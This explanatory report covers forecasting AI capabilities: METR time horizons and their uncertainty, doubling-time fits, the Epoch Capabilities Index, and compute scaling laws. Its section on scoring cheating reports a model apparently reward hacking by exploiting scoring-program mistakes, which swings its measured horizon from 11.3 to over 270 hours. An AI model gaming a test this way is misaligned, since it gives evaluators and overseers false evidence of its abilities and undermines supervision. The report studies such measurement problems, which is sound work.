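To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, was about half as long. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was better but that nobody could say by how much, so the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact.

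The shape of the curve helps explain why the interval is so wide. When b is 0.41, a gain of ten percentage points in the success rate near the middle of the curve corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Ten percentage points on the 31 long tasks is about three tasks, so if the long tasks alone determined the fit, three more successes would roughly double the estimated horizon. Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR increased their number from 14 to 31 in January, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

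METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Few of the suite's tasks are longer than that, and the longest take about 30 hours. A horizon of 50 or 100 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 would depend entirely on the formula, because METR set no tasks that long.

The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it remains usable for longer as models improve. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, well inside the range of the task suite. An analyst who had been following 50% horizons could switch to the 80% series at this point, provided the older models' values also come from the 80% series.

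### How to score cheating

A model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored such cheating, and it did not consider the measurements robust.

METR's estimate of a model's time horizon is shortest if cheating runs count as failures, longest if they count as successes, and in between if they are left out. The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about four and a half doublings. An analyst can't determine which value to use from a trend fitted to earlier models.

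How to score cheating runs depends on the policy question, though none of these treatments shows what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Scoring a cheating run as a failure understates the model's ability when it could have done the task honestly. Leaving the run out overstates that ability if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't do, because those tasks are then not counted. Counting the run as a success mixes the ability to do the work with the ability to fool the scorer. For a forecast of how much work a model can do, 11.3 hours is the most cautious of the three values and the only one below METR's 16-hour limit. For a regulator deciding how closely people need to supervise such models, the frequency of cheating matters in its own right as evidence of their propensity to cheat, and a time horizon doesn't show it.

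### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models remain weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

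If a working week is 40 hours, that is 3.3 times the 12 hours METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring. The ratio is a poor measure of progress between the two models because METR has changed the tasks. A smaller change in January moved individual values by as much as 57%. Forty hours is also inside the old interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which went up to 66 hours. "A working week" is a journalist's phrase, so a briefing that needs a precise figure should take it from METR's own post, with the success rate and the interval. The success rate matters because, if 40 hours is a 50% horizon and b is still about 0.41, the 80% horizon is only about four hours.

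Longer tasks let a suite measure longer horizons, but it is harder to measure how long they take humans. Four people attempting one 40-hour task would need 160 hours of paid expert time, and some of them would fail. METR already estimated the times for most tasks of eight hours or more, and the expense of timing people is a reason to expect the same for longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian raise another problem, which would remain even if all the times were exact. The relation between human time and difficulty is nearly straight for the tasks in the old suite, but they see no reason in advance why it should stay that way for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could go from a week to a month with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply instead, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

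### Criticisms of the chart and METR's replies

Some of the criticism concerns what people infer from the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost it on social media to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects this inference too. It gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs:

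- The human times come from people who are new to the task, such as a freelance contractor, while employees know their own projects.
- The tasks cover a narrow range of technical work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.
- Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

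I think these replies are right, but if the horizon doesn't describe what a model can do in a normal job, an analyst can't use it alone to forecast effects on employment, however well it measures progress on METR's tasks. The hours also depend on who does the task. Naam reports that an expert in the relevant field could often finish a METR task much faster than the generally skilled programmers behind the timings, with estimates of the gap as high as tenfold. At that extreme, a 40-hour task would take a specialist four hours.

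Human time also has limits as a measure of difficulty outside software. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at different absolute levels. But when it tried the method on video understanding, human time correlated only weakly with AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a later study of economically relevant tasks in which the relation was also weak. The relation is strong overall on METR's software tasks, so there is good reason to use its horizons for software, but not to apply them to legal or clinical work, for example, without a separate test.

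Other critics question the human timings. METR treats the average for each task as exact, even when it comes from a handful of attempts or from an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation and found that the confidence intervals for horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would have a larger effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

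METR also averages only the successful attempts. This probably makes hard tasks look too short, because people who would have needed much longer are more likely to give up or fail. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR, by contrast, thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the context that a professional has in their own job. Both views can be right, because the first is about how long a task takes an outsider and the second is about how long it takes an insider. The analyst has to decide whether the policy question is about outsiders or insiders.

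In ErnestScribbler's analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts every horizon equally and doesn't change the growth rate. One bias could still affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the times for easier ones. Recent models' horizons would then be too low relative to older models', so true growth would be faster than the chart shows. The analysis is a blog post whose code was almost all written by AI, so someone should replicate it before analysts rely on the exact percentages.

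Errors in the level matter most when a rule uses an absolute length. Suppose a government required extra safeguards for any model that could complete eight-hour tasks half the time. With an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a model measured at eight hours might really be at 3.5 hours or at 18. If the doubling time were four months, the date when models reach the threshold would be uncertain by almost five months each way, even if the growth rate were known exactly.

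## Fitting a trend and extending it

A time horizon describes one model, so to forecast later models, an analyst plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, fits a line and extends it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates a model's horizon, so the exponential growth on its chart is observed rather than built into the formula. The analyst must also choose which models to include and which curve to fit.

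### From horizons to a doubling time

If horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms lie on a straight line:

log₂(h) = c + s × t

Here h is the horizon in minutes, t is the release date in months, c is the line's height at t = 0, and s is the number of doublings a month, so the doubling time is 1/s months. The usual way to choose c and s is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. On this scale, a model with twice the predicted horizon is as far from the line as a model with half the predicted horizon.

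Lee lists rounded horizons for several well-known models, and four of them are enough to show the calculation:

| Model | Months since March 2023 | Horizon | log₂ of minutes | Horizon on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 4 minutes | 2.0 | 3 minutes |
| o1 | 21 | 40 minutes | 5.3 | 65 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 3 hours | 7.5 | 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 hours | 9.5 | 8.1 hours |

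The best-fit line through these points rises by 0.207 doublings a month, a doubling time of 4.8 months. Without GPT-4, the oldest model, it rises by 0.296 doublings a month, a doubling time of 3.4 months. Dropping that one model raises the estimated growth from about 5.6-fold a year to nearly 12-fold.

### Windows and task suites

METR's own estimates are just as sensitive to the starting date. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three windows, on both the old and the new version of its task suite (95% confidence intervals in brackets, where METR's table has them):

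| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

If horizons had grown at a steady rate since 2019, the longest window would give the best estimate because it has the most data. If the rate changed in 2024, the longest window's estimate is an average of the old and new rates and matches neither. The shortest window reflects a change better but is more exposed to noise. METR counts only 11 models on the new suite as state of the art, and at least one dates from 2023, so the 88.6-day figure depends on ten models at most. Most people who want to show that progress is fast quote this figure, but METR's table gives no confidence interval for it. An analyst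 should choose the window before seeing the date it produces, or show results for all three.

Changing the task suite shortened METR's estimate of the post-2023 doubling time from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings a year. The new figure falls inside the old confidence interval, but METR notes that the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so a shift this large is more surprising than the interval suggests. The shift is also larger than any effect ErnestScribbler found from errors in the human timings.

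The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the task suite doesn't matter over the long run, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and kept their old values in the fit. All the January figures also predate the March correction that lowered the horizons of the newest models, so the true doubling times on this suite are probably a little longer.

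The Information reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. That lies between the two faster rates in the table, but it doesn't show which window was right in January, because the update uses different tasks. Press accounts can also confuse the versions of METR's estimate. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original plot, but the original figure, from March 2025, was seven months. Four months is closer to the later estimate for models since 2023.

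### A worked projection

Suppose a policy depends on when models will complete tasks that take a skilled person a month or a year. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, so a work-month is about 167. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and its horizon is 12 hours. The number of doublings still needed is:

- log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8 for a work-month
- log₂(2,000 / 12) = 7.4 for a work-year

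Multiplying by the doubling time gives the number of days. At 130.8 days, for example, a work-month is 497 days away, in June 2027.

The calculation can also start from METR's newest reported value, one working week for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, a work-month is 2.1 doublings away and a work-year is 5.6.

| Doubling time | Work-month, from 12 hours in February 2026 | Work-year, from 12 hours in February 2026 | Work-month, from 40 hours in September 2026 | Work-year, from 40 hours in September 2026 |
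|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 110 days | March 2027 | April 2028 | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 130.8 days | June 2027 | September 2028 | May 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196.5 days | February 2028 | January 2030 | October 2027 | September 2029 |

Starting in September instead of February narrows the range of dates for a work-month from 13 months to 7, mainly because fewer doublings remain. The dates at the two middle rates barely move. At the fastest rate, 12 hours in February would have grown to 62 hours by September, so restarting from 40 hours makes the forecast later. At the slowest rate, it would have grown to only 25 hours, so restarting makes the forecast earlier. The 40-hour figure comes from a press report about a changed set of tasks, so these dates are rougher than they look in the table.

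All these dates are for a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon. If both horizons double every 130.8 days, a model that completes work-month tasks 80% of the time arrives in August 2028, compared with June 2027 for a 50% success rate. For a policy about unsupervised work, the choice of success rate can matter more than the choice between METR's windows.

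### Where the uncertainty comes from

Even with the window fixed, the slope of the line is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach a work-month between March and October 2027, and a work-year between April 2028 and May 2029. The second range is nearly twice as wide because an error in the slope accumulates with every doubling.

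An error in the starting point moves every projected date by the same amount. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling every 130.8 days, a trend starting at 5 hours would reach a time horizon of one work-month in November 2027, while one starting at 66 hours would have reached it in July 2026. This 16-month range is wider than the one from METR's interval for the slope, and the same is true for any projection of less than about nine doublings, or up to a horizon of roughly three work-years. Better measurement of the newest model would therefore improve a short-range forecast more than a better estimate of the growth rate.

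The analyst can reduce this problem by starting from the fitted line, which pools several models, instead of from the latest point. In the four-model example, the line gives 8.1 hours for February 2026, and starting there moves the work-month date from June to the end of August 2027. The fit still depends on the newest model, because a point at the end of the series strongly influences the slope. In the same example, the doubling time would be 5.5 months if the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, and 3.9 months if it were 66 hours. Overestimating the newest model's horizon makes the starting point too high and the growth too fast, and both errors make the forecast date too early.

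The next model may also land above or below the trend, however well the analyst knows the line. A forecast of one model's score therefore needs a wider range than a forecast of the trend. The four models in the example typically miss the line by about 0.7 doublings, or three months of progress at 130.8 days a doubling. Growth between releases is also uneven. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, lists METR's horizons for o3 (1 hour 32 minutes) and for GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes), which was released almost four months later. At that pace, the horizon would double every six and a half months. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5.2 after only two months.

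The timing of releases also affects when models cross a threshold. The line rises every day, but the best available model improves only when a developer releases a better one. If the line reaches a work-month in June and the next strong model comes out in September, models cross the threshold in September.

An analyst can combine these errors by simulation. The program randomly draws a slope, a starting point, and how far the next model lands above or below the trend line, then calculates the date and repeats this thousands of times. It should draw the slope and starting point jointly, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The spread of dates will still be too narrow if the true trend isn't a straight line.

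### Exponential, faster than exponential, or S-shaped

On an exponential path, each doubling takes the same time. On a faster-than-exponential path, each takes less time than the one before. If each takes 10% less, and the next takes d days, then n doublings take:

d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 days

As n grows, this total approaches but never exceeds 10 × d. If d is 130.8 days, starting in February 2026, the formula gives an infinite horizon in September 2029. The formula would stop describing anything METR could measure long before then.

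An S-shaped path has a ceiling, K. It looks exponential while the horizon is far below K, then slows and levels off. A common version is the logistic curve:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r is the early growth rate and m is the date at which the horizon reaches half of K. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, with a doubling time of 130.8 days (for the logistic curve, the doubling time far below the ceiling), the three paths give:

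| Path | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| Exponential | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| S-shaped with a ceiling of 200 hours | May 2028 | Never |

Moss (2026), a statistical critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite, concluded that METR's data are not enough to distinguish such paths. The S-shaped path in the table reached 12 hours in February 2026, and an exponential with the same early growth would have reached 12.8. METR's interval for that month's model is 61 hours wide, far more than the difference between them. When the S-shaped path reaches 40 hours, the exponential is at 50, a gap of a third of a doubling. A single model's horizon can easily be further than that from the trend. Horizons could therefore be approaching a ceiling of about five working weeks without any sign of it in the data so far.

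A steady acceleration is also hard to distinguish from a single change of pace. METR's doubling times fall from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the window gets shorter. A faster-than-exponential curve could produce this pattern, as could a jump from one constant rate to another in 2024 or a burst of fast progress that is about to end. All three explanations fit the past data, but they imply very different dates for reaching a work-year time horizon.

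A single model's result is weak evidence for or against a trend, as a dispute over *AI 2027* shows. This scenario of very rapid progress, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve with an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of that year. After METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called the result strong evidence against the curve, because no model that year seemed likely to do eight times better. But Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, according to Naam. The curve was therefore months ahead of the data, a much smaller miss than the GPT-5 result had suggested. METR changed its task suite in between, which may explain part of the difference, and matching one point on the curve doesn't show that the rest of it is right.

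For a forecast of two or three doublings, the exponential is a reasonable default because the faster path gives similar dates. The possibility of a ceiling needs separate treatment because a ceiling could delay even a work-month horizon by a year. Evidence for or against a ceiling has to come from outside the horizon data, such as from the supply of computing power.

### The pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index

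Trends in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are linear in the score, so analysts give the slope in points a year rather than a doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, though new benchmarks may have exaggerated the change. Using data up to December 2025, it estimated that the best score had since risen by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The newer data show frontier progress continuing at about the faster rate.

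METR's time horizons have grown at a similar rate. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 to 3 times a year, or once every 122 to 130 days. METR's figure for models since 2023 is 131 days.

Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation with the original version of the index, which uses larger units. They found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and converted capability into a time horizon with this formula:

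time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A yearly increase of 0.55 in C multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. (The paper gives around five months in its main text, but about four in a footnote with the same calculation.) Ho and colleagues then extended the line three years, to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, and estimated the corresponding time horizon at 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

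Their formula converts a score of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours. That is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks, neither of which matches the 17-week figure, so anyone using that figure should first check how the paper rounds the score and defines a week. The 1,900 hours are close to the work-year that METR's 130.8-day rate gives for September 2028, but Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's horizons, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. If the relation between ECI and horizons changes on longer tasks, the conversion will be wrong even if the ECI keeps rising at the same rate.

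Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5 on the ECI. Adding 14 to 15 points a year gives a frontier score of about 184 to 186 at the end of 2027. The choice of growth rate changes the forecast by less than two points, while Epoch's plausible range for the starting score is more than six points wide.

### One company or the whole frontier

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and its trend seems different. After investigating the company's research for 11 weeks, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

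The estimate depends on which models the analyst includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors), Zvi says that recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, he adds, an analyst could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and no other change in pace.

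dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with no trend lines, with public models only, and with separate lines for different model families. dprkay's favoured reading is a large jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's data count against a jump alone, in dprkay's view, but fit a jump combined with a steeper slope quite well. These are one forum user's charts, made with an AI model's help, and Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the underlying data.

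Whether progress jumped once or sped up matters more for the forecast than for the past. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year and then gained 29 in one year. If the extra 14 points were a single jump, the index would gain 30 points over the next two years, but if the slope had changed, it would gain 58. The time horizon doubles with every five points, so the 28-point gap is 5.6 doublings, and the two forecasts of the time horizon would differ by a factor of almost 50. The analyst needs several more models after the jump to tell which explanation is right, and unreleased models help because they add data points sooner.

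Faster growth at one company also doesn't mean that the frontier is advancing faster. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leading models. A developer that starts behind and catches up will improve faster than the frontier over that period, but it can't keep gaining from catch-up afterward. A rule that applies to all developers is better based on the trend in the best models from any company, which rises 14 points a year by Epoch's latest estimate.

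## Predicting capability from training compute

A trend plotted against release dates shows how fast models have improved, but not why. One cause is training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models. If analysts knew how capability depends on compute, they could use forecasts of compute to forecast capability, including what to expect if compute grew more slowly. Researchers can predict fairly accurately how compute reduces a model's error in predicting text, but it is much harder to predict from this error what the model will be able to do.

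### From compute to loss

In its initial training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law to their losses:

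L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. A sets how large it is, and a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
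- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss due to limited training, with B and b playing the same roles.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They tested their results by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

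Suppose a developer has ten times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so each grows by √10, or about 3.2 times, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The formula then gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86

These coefficients turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the exponents too much. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The two versions give these losses:

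| Training compute | Loss, 2022 coefficients | Loss, corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5.9 × 10²³ operations) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times as much | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The original and corrected fits differ by 0.04 in their predicted loss for Chinchilla. But the loss that the original fit predicted at ten times Chinchilla's compute would take about 800 times Chinchilla's compute under the corrected fit. Most of the difference comes from the estimates of E, the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe directly and which matters more the further the analyst extrapolates.

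The original paper also gave too narrow an interval, only 0.001 wide, for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Their own interval is about 50 times as wide, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a similar width from an independent reading of the same chart. Both reanalyses support the original paper's main finding that model size and training text should grow together.

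More recent experiments confirm that E is hard to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 training runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data and in some tests predicted the performance of models about ten times larger, but they diverged further out because the estimates of E varied widely. The experiments also needed careful tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and the law was accurate only with 256. A scaling law based on a few small, badly tuned models may therefore reflect the tuning more than the effect of scale.

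### Why a forecast of loss is not a forecast of ability

If loss falls from 1.94 to 1.86, the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 15.6%. This doesn't show whether the model has learned to write a working exploit, because loss is an average over all the text, and only a small part of that text tests any particular skill.

The ranking of models by loss also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. The collection that appeared to give better CoQA results for a given loss changed when they measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

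Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training text stays the same. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues cites evidence that models trained on the same text and with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their size or design differs. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs. Loss is less useful for comparing models from different companies or generations, because their training text usually differs.

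### GPT-4 and the dispute over sudden abilities

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's coding results by fitting a curve to much smaller training runs and extrapolating across a thousandfold difference in compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The company predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible while the model still fails nearly every time. The average improved smoothly, although performance on some individual problems did not.

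This is good evidence that a developer can predict some abilities of its next model. But OpenAI had two advantages that outside analysts usually lack. It knew exactly how much compute it had used, and it could choose a test and a scale on which its smaller models improved steadily.

At about the same time, researchers were arguing over whether such predictions were possible for most tasks. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small models and appear once models pass a certain size. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jump can come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task is to produce ten digits, and an answer counts only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others, a steady improvement per digit gives the following scores:

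| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly. Schaeffer's argument explains some cases but probably not all. Krajewski and colleagues also cite Du and colleagues (2024), who found real breaks once loss fell below a certain level. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite tasks on which jumps persist whichever measure researchers use.

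The right-hand column often matters most for policy, since an attack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do no harm. The jump in danger is then real even if the underlying skill improves gradually. But Schaeffer's argument suggests that testers can get earlier warning by recording how many steps each model completes. In the 32-step network attack that the UK's AI Security Institute simulates, this will show progress well before a model completes all 32.

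### How well researchers can predict task scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often the score had a straight-line relation to a transformed version of the loss. They found one for only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to read, or showed no trend. Models still improved on the tasks where scores jumped suddenly, but such jumps are hard to predict from smaller models.

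How scores on a task change with scale can also depend on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and the trends differed clearly on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's scores followed a clean scaling law while the other's went up and down. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. An analyst therefore can't assume that a scaling law found for one group's models applies to another's.

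Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, got much better results by predicting scores directly from compute. Their law is:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. If a model scores 1% and α is 0.2 (an illustrative value), successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 5%, 16%, 31%, 48% and 63%. The gains start small, grow and then shrink, so this simple law can also produce what looks like a sudden ability.

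Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a school maths test. In a further comparison, the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 for methods that predict loss first and then convert it into a score. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second.

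These errors are small, but the test covered only a 6.7-fold range of compute, equal to about 14 months of progress at fivefold growth a year. The largest models used about 4 × 10²² operations, some 2,500 times less than the 10²⁶ in the Illinois Act. The models in the test were all trained in the same way, and a second set trained only on web text scored at chance level on code and maths. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance. The law therefore describes how an ability grows once it has appeared, but can't be used to predict when it will first appear.

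More flexible methods reduce the error further. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a neural network trained to predict how scores develop had an average error of 2.0 points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped law. The network takes a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens as input, which outsiders can get for some open models but rarely for closed ones.

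### Predicting the best score at a given compute

The studies so far mostly concern models straight after pre-training, but people use models that developers have trained further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the best finished models do at each level of pre-training compute. The researchers collected results for about 7,000 models, most of them open, and fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and 54% on a set of hard maths problems.

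Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curve stays valid by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point error is large here, because it could mean that 4% of models are above the curve instead of the intended 2%. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. Most of the periods were only three months long, and the researchers compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the test provides little evidence about models larger than any in the data.

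Maths was the clearest exception, as newer models kept exceeding the old curve. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the maths problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this gain came from extra compute, because a model of fixed size can be trained on more text. But pre-trained models were already close to the best achievable scores on knowledge tests and well below them on maths, where later training added much more. Pre-training compute therefore predicts a model's knowledge better than its reasoning. This seriously limits its use for the minister's question about cyberattacks, which take many steps of reasoning.

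### What training compute leaves out

Applying any of these formulas to a frontier model requires knowing its training compute, which developers of closed models now rarely publish. Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because models increasingly improve in ways that pre-training compute doesn't measure.

Algorithmic efficiency is the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Chinchilla, for example, used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, but performed better. Gopher was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Under the corrected scaling law, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters would reach Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

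Published estimates of the efficiency gain range from about 3 to about 60 times a year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, the combined effect after two years equals a 225-fold increase in compute at the lowest estimate and a 90,000-fold increase at the highest. Because the range is so wide, an analyst can't turn a compute forecast into a reliable forecast of ability without checking it against measured scores.

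Ho and colleagues show why the estimates vary so much. They assume that a model's capability, on the original scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The value of k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share data and methods. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Because k is in the exponent, a small difference in k changes this factor a great deal. Each family had only four models, and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. The lowest value gives a factor of about 20 a year, and the highest about 4. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

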